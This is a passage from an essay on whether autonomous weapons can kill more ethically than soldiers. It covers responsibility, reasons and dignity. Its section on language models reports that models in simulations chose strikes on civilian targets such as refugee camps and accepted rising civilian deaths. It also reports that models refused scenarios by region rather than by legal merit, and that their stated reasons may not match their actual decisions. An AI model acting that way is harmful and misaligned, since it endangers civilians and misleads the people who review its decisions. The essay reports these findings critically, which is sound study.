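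People can cause such failures deliberately. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes engineers who spent six days training a robot's software to detect Marines by having them walk around it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. Even a frightened human guard would have noticed the box. The zebra stripes that appeared on Russian trucks in 2026 seem to rely on the same weakness. Civilians may also confuse the software by accident, for example by carrying a mattress on their heads as they flee.

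### Language models as commanders

Since about 2023, armed forces have been trying out large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as planning aids. These models could in principle weigh a description of a situation as a lawyer would, which Arkin's table cannot do. Two studies tested how the models choose targets.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, published in October 2025, tested three models in 30 simulated crises each. Each crisis lasted 14 turns and involved six imaginary countries, all run by the same model. On each turn, a country could take up to three actions from a menu of 30. Fifteen of these were attacks: five on military targets, five on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on "dual-use" targets such as a bridge or a power station, which serve both soldiers and civilians and may or may not be lawful to attack.

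| Model | Crises with at least one attack on a civilian target | Average number of such attacks per crisis |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 (Meta) | about two-thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | about one-third | 1.50 |
| Gemini-2.5 (Google) | about one-sixth | 0.90 |

The study also assigned an expected number of civilian deaths to each attack on a civilian or dual-use target, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. So the models accepted more expected civilian deaths as a crisis went on, although they had no anger that could explain the increase.

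The figures in the first column are less alarming than they look, because six countries taking three actions a turn for 14 turns can take up to 252 actions per crisis. Even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target in only about 1.4% of them. The study acknowledges that the menu may also have encouraged violence, because half of its options were attacks. Still, the models never needed to attack a refugee camp, since they could always have chosen something else. The study had no human players, so it can't show whether officers would have done better.

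Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, tested newer models on more realistic problems. They wrote 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and asked nine models what to do. Experts in military law had turned the legal rules into checklists, which three AI models used to mark the answers. The compliance score is the percentage of times a model's recommendation followed a legal rule when one applied.

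| Model | Named the rule that applied | Complied with it | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.4% | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 84.1% | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.3% | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 70.1% | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (small) | 30.2% | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (small) | 25.4% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

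The larger models' violations were mostly subtle, such as misjudging proportionality when several aims competed. The small models often recommended striking hospitals without mentioning their legal protection. Three of the models in the table (Claude, GPT and DeepSeek) were also the judges, so their scores may be less reliable. In a check on 27 scenarios, AI judges using the checklists agreed with human experts about 89% of the time on average.

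Small models matter because a weapon that has lost its communications link can use only its onboard computer. Li and colleagues ran their small models on a laptop. When they compressed Llama-3.2-3B to make it faster, its compliance fell from 31.0% to 7.5%, and it still averaged 17 seconds per decision, well over their five-second limit. A drone cut off above a supply road could not have consulted the model that scored 92%. Better chips and better small models may change this, and developers have released stronger models since these tests.

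Even the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, made worse military decisions when information was missing or contradictory. Its decisions scored 0.84 out of 1 with full information, 0.74 when the researchers removed 40% of it, and 0.48 when they replaced 40% with conflicting reports. The models rarely became more cautious. Instead, they tended to pick one version of events and ignore the rest. The Vincennes crew made a very similar error, which Arkin expected machines to avoid.

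### Knowing the rule and obeying it

A machine can break a rule because it failed to notice that the rule applied, or it can notice and break the rule anyway. Better recognition would fix only the first problem.

Li and colleagues conclude that failing to notice the rules is the main cause of violations, because the models that named more of the rules also complied with more. This doesn't follow, since stronger models could be better at both tasks for unrelated reasons. If the two percentages for Claude count the same occasions, it missed the rule on 9.6% of them and broke it on 8.0%. The violations could then all have involved rules it missed, or rules it had just named. To settle this, the researchers would need to report how often a model named a rule and then broke it.

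*Red Lines* provides some evidence that noticing a target is civilian isn't enough to stop a model from choosing it. The models sometimes chose an option labelled as a strike on a refugee camp, a label that leaves little doubt about the target. Vals AI's finding that models asked to pick targets often chose civilians supports the same conclusion.

Five models could reason step by step before answering, and asking them to do so raised their compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Their written reasoning often included a check on whether the target was a protected site. The film clips had a similar effect on soldiers, who presumably already knew not to wreck people's houses but needed to have that in mind at the time.

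Refusals are a poor sign of legal judgement. OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models all refused scenarios connected with the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any of the equally violent scenarios set in the former Soviet Union. A weapon that behaved this way would hold its fire according to how sensitive the region was for its developer, regardless of who the target was.

### What the laboratories said

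AI companies have good reason to advertise what their models can do, so their doubts carry some weight. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, said publicly that the best AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. He thought such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and it moved to cut Anthropic out of military work when the company refused.

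OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same week. It said its models would not direct autonomous weapons and would run only in data centres, not on devices such as drones. But the contract wording it published ruled out directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and the Pentagon's directive does not require a person to approve every shot.

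Amodei's judgement suggests that in early 2026 a company with commercial reasons to say otherwise did not think its general-purpose models were ready for the job Arkin had in mind. It does not apply to a Harpy's library of radar signals, which does one narrow job. Nor was he comparing the models with soldiers, who are not very reliable either.

### What a fair comparison would need

Nobody has yet published a test in which soldiers and an autonomous weapon face the same situations and the same judges score both. Such a test is feasible, at least in simulation, and several details of its design could change the result.

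A fair test would have to give the robot and the soldiers the same missions and the same information. If the robot guards an empty border while the soldiers patrol a city, the robot will look more ethical whatever its software is like. Li and colleagues told their models in writing where the hospital was, whereas a soldier has to work that out in a street full of smoke. Either the machine should work from its own sensors, or the soldiers should get the same written summary. At least one group of soldiers should operate the robot by remote control, to separate the benefit of being out of danger from the benefit of the software.

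Testers would also have to count how often soldiers and robots held back from lawful attacks. In an invented example, soldiers and a robot each face 1,000 situations, 100 of which include a lawful target.

| | Lawful attacks made | Lawful attacks withheld | Unlawful attacks made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 90 | 10 | 9 |
| Cautious robot | 40 | 60 | 3 |
| Robot that never fires | 0 | 100 | 0 |

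If unlawful attacks were the only measure, a robot that never fires would be best, but no army would buy it. The cautious robot makes a third as many unlawful attacks as the soldiers, but it lets 60 lawful targets go, and some of them may kill people the next day. Some of its advantage may come from its stricter orders. If soldiers under equally strict rules of engagement also made only three unlawful attacks and passed up only 40 lawful ones, they would be doing better than the robot. Testers should therefore compare the two at the same level of caution.

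If unlawful attacks are rare, it takes a very large test to show that a machine commits them no more often than soldiers do. If soldiers attack unlawfully once in 1,000 situations, a machine would have to handle about 3,000 without a single unlawful attack before testers could be 95% confident that its rate was no higher. Those situations would have to include snow, crowds, and people trying to fool the machine.

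Even this calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is closer to true of soldiers than of software. A tired soldier who mistakes a crutch for a rifle does so at one checkpoint. If an army installs the same program at 500 checkpoints, the program could make that mistake at all of them on the same night. Testers would therefore also have to estimate how many people one undiscovered fault could kill before anyone corrected it.

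## Objections to letting even a well-behaved machine kill

Suppose an army's robots have passed such a test, and the other three premises hold too. A drone that loses its link over a supply road can weigh a fuel truck against a minibus and choose as well as a good officer would. Some philosophers think the army should still not use it, for reasons that greater accuracy would not address. They argue that nobody could fairly be held responsible for the drone's mistakes, that it cannot kill for the right reasons, or that it fails to treat the people it kills as people.

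### The responsibility gap

The phrase "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, which is about machines that learn. Matthias holds that people are responsible only for what they can control. With an ordinary product, control passes from the maker to the user. A man who burns his house down with a candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A learning machine doesn't fit this arrangement because it keeps changing after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and because such lifts learn by trial and error, an error doesn't show that anyone built the lift badly.

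Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who would be to blame for a war crime. In his example, an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It knows that they want to surrender and kills them anyway, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial. Sparrow's argument that nobody can fairly take the pilot's place runs roughly like this:

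1. An army may use a weapon only if it is normally possible to hold someone justly responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. Nobody can justly blame the programmers for a choice they could neither foresee nor control.
3. Nobody can justly blame the commander for a choice that his orders did not determine.
4. Nobody can justly blame the machine, because nobody can punish it.
5. There is nobody else to blame.

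Therefore, an army may not use a weapon that really chooses for itself.

Sparrow defends the first premise by saying that killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin. The premise includes the word "normally" because he accepts that some deaths in war are accidents and nobody's fault. He objects to weapons that make such deaths typical. He also limits the argument to future machines, because the autonomous weapons of 2007 seemed to him more like artillery, whose shells sometimes land in the wrong place.

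On the second premise, Sparrow would blame programmers for negligence, but not for what a machine learned after it left them. He compares them to parents whose children have left home. The comparison is too generous because manufacturers, unlike parents, decide how much their creations may change, test thousands of copies and sell them to an army. A manufacturer can also stop a weapon from learning in the field. That solves only part of the problem because, as Matthias points out, nobody can look inside a neural network, the kind of program behind most image recognition, and read what it has learned, so its makers can only test how it behaves.

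The third premise doesn't account for how much a commander can know. If tests show that a drone wrongly attacks someone on one flight in a thousand, a commander who orders 500 flights accepts about a 39% chance of at least one wrongful attack (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39). He doesn't control what the drone does on any particular flight, but he decides where and how often it flies, and whether to use drones at all. It is therefore fair to ask him to justify that risk.

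The legal doctrine of command responsibility doesn't quite fit autonomous weapons. It makes a commander guilty of his subordinates' crimes if he knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. A machine has no criminal intent, so there may be no crime for him to have prevented. Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) holds that such machines "can only malfunction or make mistakes". The reasoning behind the doctrine still covers some cases. If a commander hears that his drones have bombed surrendering soldiers and sends the same drones out the next day, he has no excuse for the deaths that follow, though he may have a good one for the earlier deaths.

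Sparrow compares advanced robots to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but too young to take the blame. Yet courts do blame the adults, as when the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga in 2012 of recruiting children under 15 and using them in fighting. Prosecutors didn't have to show that he controlled what each child did, because using the children was itself the crime.

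Whoever sends a robot recklessly is to blame for the deaths it causes. If sending it wasn't reckless, the deaths look like the accidents that Sparrow accepts. He could reply that the bombing of the surrendering column was no accident, because the aircraft chose it. But this reply works only if the machine's choices are its own in much the way a soldier's are, and those of Moor's explicit ethical agent need not be.

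### Accepting blame in advance

An officer could agree beforehand to take the blame, as Arkin's responsibility advisor requires. MacIntosh (2017) sees little that is philosophically new here, because sending a robot into battle is much like sending a soldier into battle or a lawyer into a trial. In each case, someone appoints an agent they don't directly control, and law and morality already regulate such arrangements. Unlike a soldier or a lawyer, however, a robot can't answer for its own share of what happens, so someone else has to answer for it.

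Sparrow thinks it would be unjust to punish an officer for something he couldn't control. The officer's consent helps only if he understood the risk and could have refused it. A lieutenant who must sign or lose his post has little freedom to refuse. It would be fairer to ask the general who approved the weapon after reading the test results to accept that risk. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) opens with Admiral Hyman Rickover's 1961 remark that you may delegate responsibility but you still have it. That is a good rule for generals, but a court couldn't use it to decide how much punishment a general deserves.

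A state can also answer for deaths when no individual can. It owes compensation for violations by its armed forces whether or not a court convicts anyone. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655, although it admitted no legal liability and had put no officer on trial. A state can explain a death and pay compensation for it, so the fifth premise is false if that is what being responsible means. But if being responsible means deserving punishment, a payment from public funds is a poor substitute and may do little to make the next captain more careful.

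Wars fought by people have responsibility gaps too. People made every decision in the Kabul strike, and the Pentagon punished none of them. Sparrow therefore has to show that killings with nobody to blame would be more common with robots, since a single one would not prove his case.

The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller suggest judging armed robots as we judge a bridge. If engineers build a bridge to survive the worst rain in 500 years and a once-in-1,000-years storm destroys it, nobody is to blame. On their view, an army may use armed robots if these put non-combatants at less risk than soldiers would, and if the risk is as low as technology allows. In The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, the philosopher Zac Cogley objects that an army could excuse a better-trained battalion in the same way, although a member who committed a war crime would still deserve blame.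 That is a good objection if the robot chooses as freely as a soldier, but a robot that applies rules and values people have given it is more like the bridge.

### Punishing the machine

The fourth premise rests on Sparrow's view that punishment must cause suffering. Nobody would think a robot had been punished for a massacre because its gears needed oil or it couldn't play chess online. A robot that could suffer in a way that moved us would be a person, so sending it to war would still put a person at risk. In *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots*, Marchant, Allenby and colleagues report a similar doubt from Asaro, who thinks deterrence and rehabilitation make little sense for a robot.

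Cogley replies that blame not only hurts wrongdoers but also marks their acts as wrong and teaches them not to repeat them. He imagines a robot with "machine guilt", a state that registers criticism and changes how the robot judges similar situations, whereas Arkin's version of guilt only took weapons away. The robot would feel no pain, so an army could send it to war without endangering anyone, and he thinks it could still deserve blame. He objects to sending out a robot that *cannot* respond to moral considerations or criticism. If he is right, the responsibility gap is a reason to build ethical machines rather than reject them.

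*Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior* (St Amant, Brewer and Fields, 2018), a technical note from the US Army Research Laboratory, gives reasons to doubt that a robot could be to blame. It argues that today's robots don't care about anything, so nothing people do to them really holds them to account. It may also be unclear which robot to blame. The accused robot might be an exact copy of the one that fired, have newer software, or make its decisions on servers it shares with other robots. When one robot makes a serious mistake, an army updates every copy, which is sensible but treats the innocent copies like the guilty one. Cogley's proposal would also be too convenient for armies, since a general would much rather scrap a drone than face a court.

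An ethical program could still help investigators find the person responsible. If a governor like Arkin's recorded which rule it applied and how much harm it predicted, investigators could see whether the sensors mistook a bus for an army lorry or the necessity table permitted the deaths. In the second case, whoever filled in the table would have to justify it. Matthias notes that people can inspect and correct programs that store their knowledge as explicit rules. A weapon that generated its own explanations, as a language model can, would be less useful to investigators. Fenoglio cites research that found such models' awareness of their own internal states highly unreliable, so the recorded reason might not be why the weapon fired.

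The same program could also help people avoid blame. The more discretion a weapon has, the less its makers and commander can foresee its actions, which strengthens Sparrow's second and third premises. And an officer could say that the ethics software had cleared the attack. How well this excuse works depends partly on how readily people blame machines.

### Experiments on blame

People blame robots more readily than philosophers might expect. In an experiment by Peter Kahn and colleagues (2012), described in The Gradient, people played a game of finding seven objects while a robot called Robovie kept score. The game was easy enough for everyone to succeed, but Robovie always insisted that they had found only five. Hidden experimenters controlled the robot, though 71% of the players thought it was acting by itself. 65% considered Robovie at least partly accountable. None said this of a vending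 machine, while most considered a person fully accountable.

*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017) reports three surveys in which people read about a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI agent that had to decide whether to fire a missile at a terrorist compound. Firing might kill a child, and cancelling might allow a terrorist attack. Participants read what the decision-maker chose and rated how much blame it deserved. About 72% were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI agent, but only 51% about the autonomous drone. Among those who were comfortable, more than 80% thought the decision-maker should fire, whether it was a person or a machine.

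However, people blamed the pilot more for cancelling than for firing, while the choice made less difference to how much they blamed the machines. Malle and colleagues explain that a pilot who fires seems to be doing what his superiors want, which gives him a justification, whereas people less readily think of a machine as having superiors.

If that explanation is right, an attack by a machine may seem less like the army's own act. People who hear that a machine fired may ask only what was wrong with it, and not who gave the order, as they might if a pilot had fired. The surveys don't establish this, because they measured blame only for the agent that made the choice, not for its commanders. The results on blame for the drone also leave out nearly half of the people who read about it, because those people were not comfortable judging it.

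Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, studied harm that a person and a machine cause together while acting independently. They ran three studies with 628 participants, using stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. In the first two, participants blamed an agent more if it broke a rule than if it kept it, by about the same amount for people and machines. The third study also found a compensatory pattern, in which blame for one agent was linked to blame for the other. An officer might therefore escape some blame if he could show that the machine had broken a rule.

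These studies show whom people blame, which may differ from who deserves blame. A court would also hear evidence about who approved the weapon and what the tests had shown. Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, describes "moral enmeshment" in teams that combine a machine's precision with a person's grasp of the situation. The phrase suits a soldier who launches a drone and watches it choose a target, because he is involved in the attack even though he didn't choose the target himself.

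### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raised a different objection in 2015, which would apply even if the machine never made a mistake. It runs:

1. Whoever decides to kill someone in war should do so for the right reasons, such as the threat that person poses.
2. Acting for a reason requires attitudes that machines lack, such as believing that something counts in favour of an act.
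3. So a machine that kills the right person does not do so for the right reasons.

Therefore, there is a serious moral reason not to let machines decide whom to kill.

Purves and his colleagues accept that other considerations could outweigh this reason, for instance if the machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. So their argument, even if it is right, doesn't support an absolute ban. They ask us to imagine a sociopathic soldier who is unmoved by moral reasons. Most people would be uneasy about sending him to war, and more uneasy about a policy of recruiting many soldiers like him.

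A soldier who kills lawfully from a bad motive is a harder test for the first premise. Suppose an enemy machine-gunner is firing on a squad as it crosses a field, and a rifleman shoots him to save the squad. Then suppose the rifleman shoots him out of hatred for his race instead. The gunner is a lawful target in both cases, the same people survive, and the second rifleman has not committed murder. His motive reflects badly on *him*. It is also a good reason to take his rifle away, since he may later shoot someone he hates who is trying to surrender. But that worry doesn't apply to the machine, because Purves and his colleagues assume that it chooses as well as a good soldier.

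They could say that the second killing was still wrong in one respect. Perhaps it was, but nobody would say that the squad should have died because the only man who could save it was a racist. Motives therefore seem to matter less than lives, which fits their view that fewer mistakes could outweigh the objection.

A machine differs from both riflemen because it has no motive. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that sending weapons that cannot act for the wrong reasons is better than sending soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. On this view, a concern with reasons would favour soldiers only if they were ideal. The comparison with real soldiers is fair, but the argument assumes that killing for no reason of one's own is better than killing for a bad one. Someone who finds the sociopath more disturbing than the racist would disagree.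 James Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, rejects the original argument as unsound.

The objection has an odd result when applied to landmines. Purves and his colleagues concede that it would count against a mine that can tell soldiers from civilians, but not against an ordinary mine, which doesn't select targets. They don't conclude that armies should use the ordinary mine, because sparing civilians also matters. Still, it is strange that the ability to spare civilians would give a mine a moral defect. It seems more natural to say that neither mine acts for reasons, and that what matters is why someone laid it.

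An explicit ethical agent might also meet the demand for reasons. Formosa and Ryan adopt Moor's description of such agents as acting *from* ethics, not merely in accordance with it. A drone that breaks off an attack because people have surrendered represents their surrender and acts on it. If that counts as acting for a reason, the second premise is false. If acting for a reason requires consciousness, no existing drone can do it, but neither can a missile, so the objection depends on treating the drone as the killer rather than as the weapon of whoever launched it.

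### Respect and dignity

Asaro's case for having a human being judge each attack rests partly on human dignity. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, looks for the moral principle behind this thought, and finds it in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that we must treat people as persons even when we are trying to kill them. The objection can be put like this:

1. Anyone who kills an enemy must still respect him as a person.
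2. This respect requires a human being to consider him and decide to kill him.
3. When a machine chooses its own target, no human being does this.

Therefore, killing someone with such a machine is disrespectful, even if he is a lawful target.

Taken literally, the second premise would rule out much of ordinary war. An officer who launches a cruise missile at a point 1,000 kilometres away probably doesn't know who is there, and a gunner shelling a trench may never see the soldiers in it. When someone lays a landmine, it may not even be settled whom it will kill. Sparrow himself raises the missile and mine examples, and concludes that if people can use these weapons and still respect their victims, not knowing whom a robot will kill doesn't by itself make respect impossible.

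A critic could answer that landmines *are* disrespectful. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, but mainly because they go on killing and injuring civilians long after a war, not because they insult soldiers. It is harder to call bombing a barracks disrespectful, because somebody has at least considered that particular building and has reason to think that soldiers are inside. A commander who releases a drone over twenty kilometres of road may have considered only a type of vehicle. This difference is real but one of degree, and it shrinks if the drone searches a smaller area for a shorter time.

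Sparrow thinks the objection is strongest if the robot itself does the killing, because then no person has any relation to the victim. But a robot without moral agency looks more like a tool, and he argues that using a tool can still express contempt, because what counts as respect depends partly on convention. He compares this to mutilating corpses, which causes the dead no suffering but is a war crime because of what it expresses. He cites a survey that found strong hostility to robots killing people, and argues that this shared feeling is enough to justify a treaty. He admits that a case based on convention is weaker than critics of these weapons might like.

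Public opinion can also change. Horowitz found in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016) that Americans supported autonomous weapons more when told that other countries or armed groups were developing them. A convention against robots might not survive the first war in which robots saved many of a country's own soldiers. A treaty could help preserve the convention, but only if states signed it before public opinion changed.

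In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins look for a basis that depends less on opinion. They hold that soldiers on both sides give up their right not to be attacked, but only to other human beings, so a robot that attacks a soldier does so without his permission. It isn't obvious why soldiers would accept exactly those terms. A conscript who already faces mines and shells might care less about what chose him as a target than about whether it would let him surrender.

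Civilians may prefer the robot too. Sparrow discusses a claim that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by Pakistan's own army, which did far more damage. He replies that people who must choose between two dangers that others impose on them haven't really consented to either. He is right about consent, but choosing the weapon more likely to kill these people would not show them more respect.

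Sparrow also argues that the proper standard for sparing civilians may be perfection. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters can't excuse himself by saying that others kill three. The soldier has no excuse, but a government choosing between soldiers and robots has to expect mistakes from both. It could also send neither, and respect for civilians sometimes requires that.

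The dignity objection also doesn't support a ban on all autonomous weapons. It doesn't apply to a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, and it applies less to a Harpy, which targets radars, than to a drone that targets people. The Red Cross proposal makes a similar distinction between people and objects.

### Machines that do not kill

The responsibility gap applies beyond weapons. Besides the lift, Matthias discusses a cancer-testing program that may tell healthy people they are ill, in places without a senior pathologist. He also imagines a robot pet that learns to gallop to save its battery and runs into a small child. The same question of responsibility could arise if someone died in a field that the software mapping mines in Ukraine had marked as clear.

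Money may be enough for the less serious harms. Matthias notes that societies already use taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Insurance could make up for a missed business meeting, but a widow who received a payout still wouldn't know why a robot had killed her husband. Sparrow's first premise is also specifically about what armies owe to the people they kill, so a responsibility gap that ruled out a weapon wouldn't necessarily rule out a lift.

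The objection about reasons also applies to a driverless car that must hit one person or another. Purves and his colleagues hoped to avoid condemning such cars. Unlike the drone, a car rarely faces this choice, and its purpose is to carry people safely. This weakens the objection for cars but doesn't remove it, because the car, like the drone, doesn't act for the right reasons.

The dignity objection to automated killing doesn't apply to these machines, because nobody uses them to attack anyone. A similar objection could still arise if software denied someone parole and no official reviewed the case. None of the three objections applies to a bomb-disposal robot as long as a technician is steering it.
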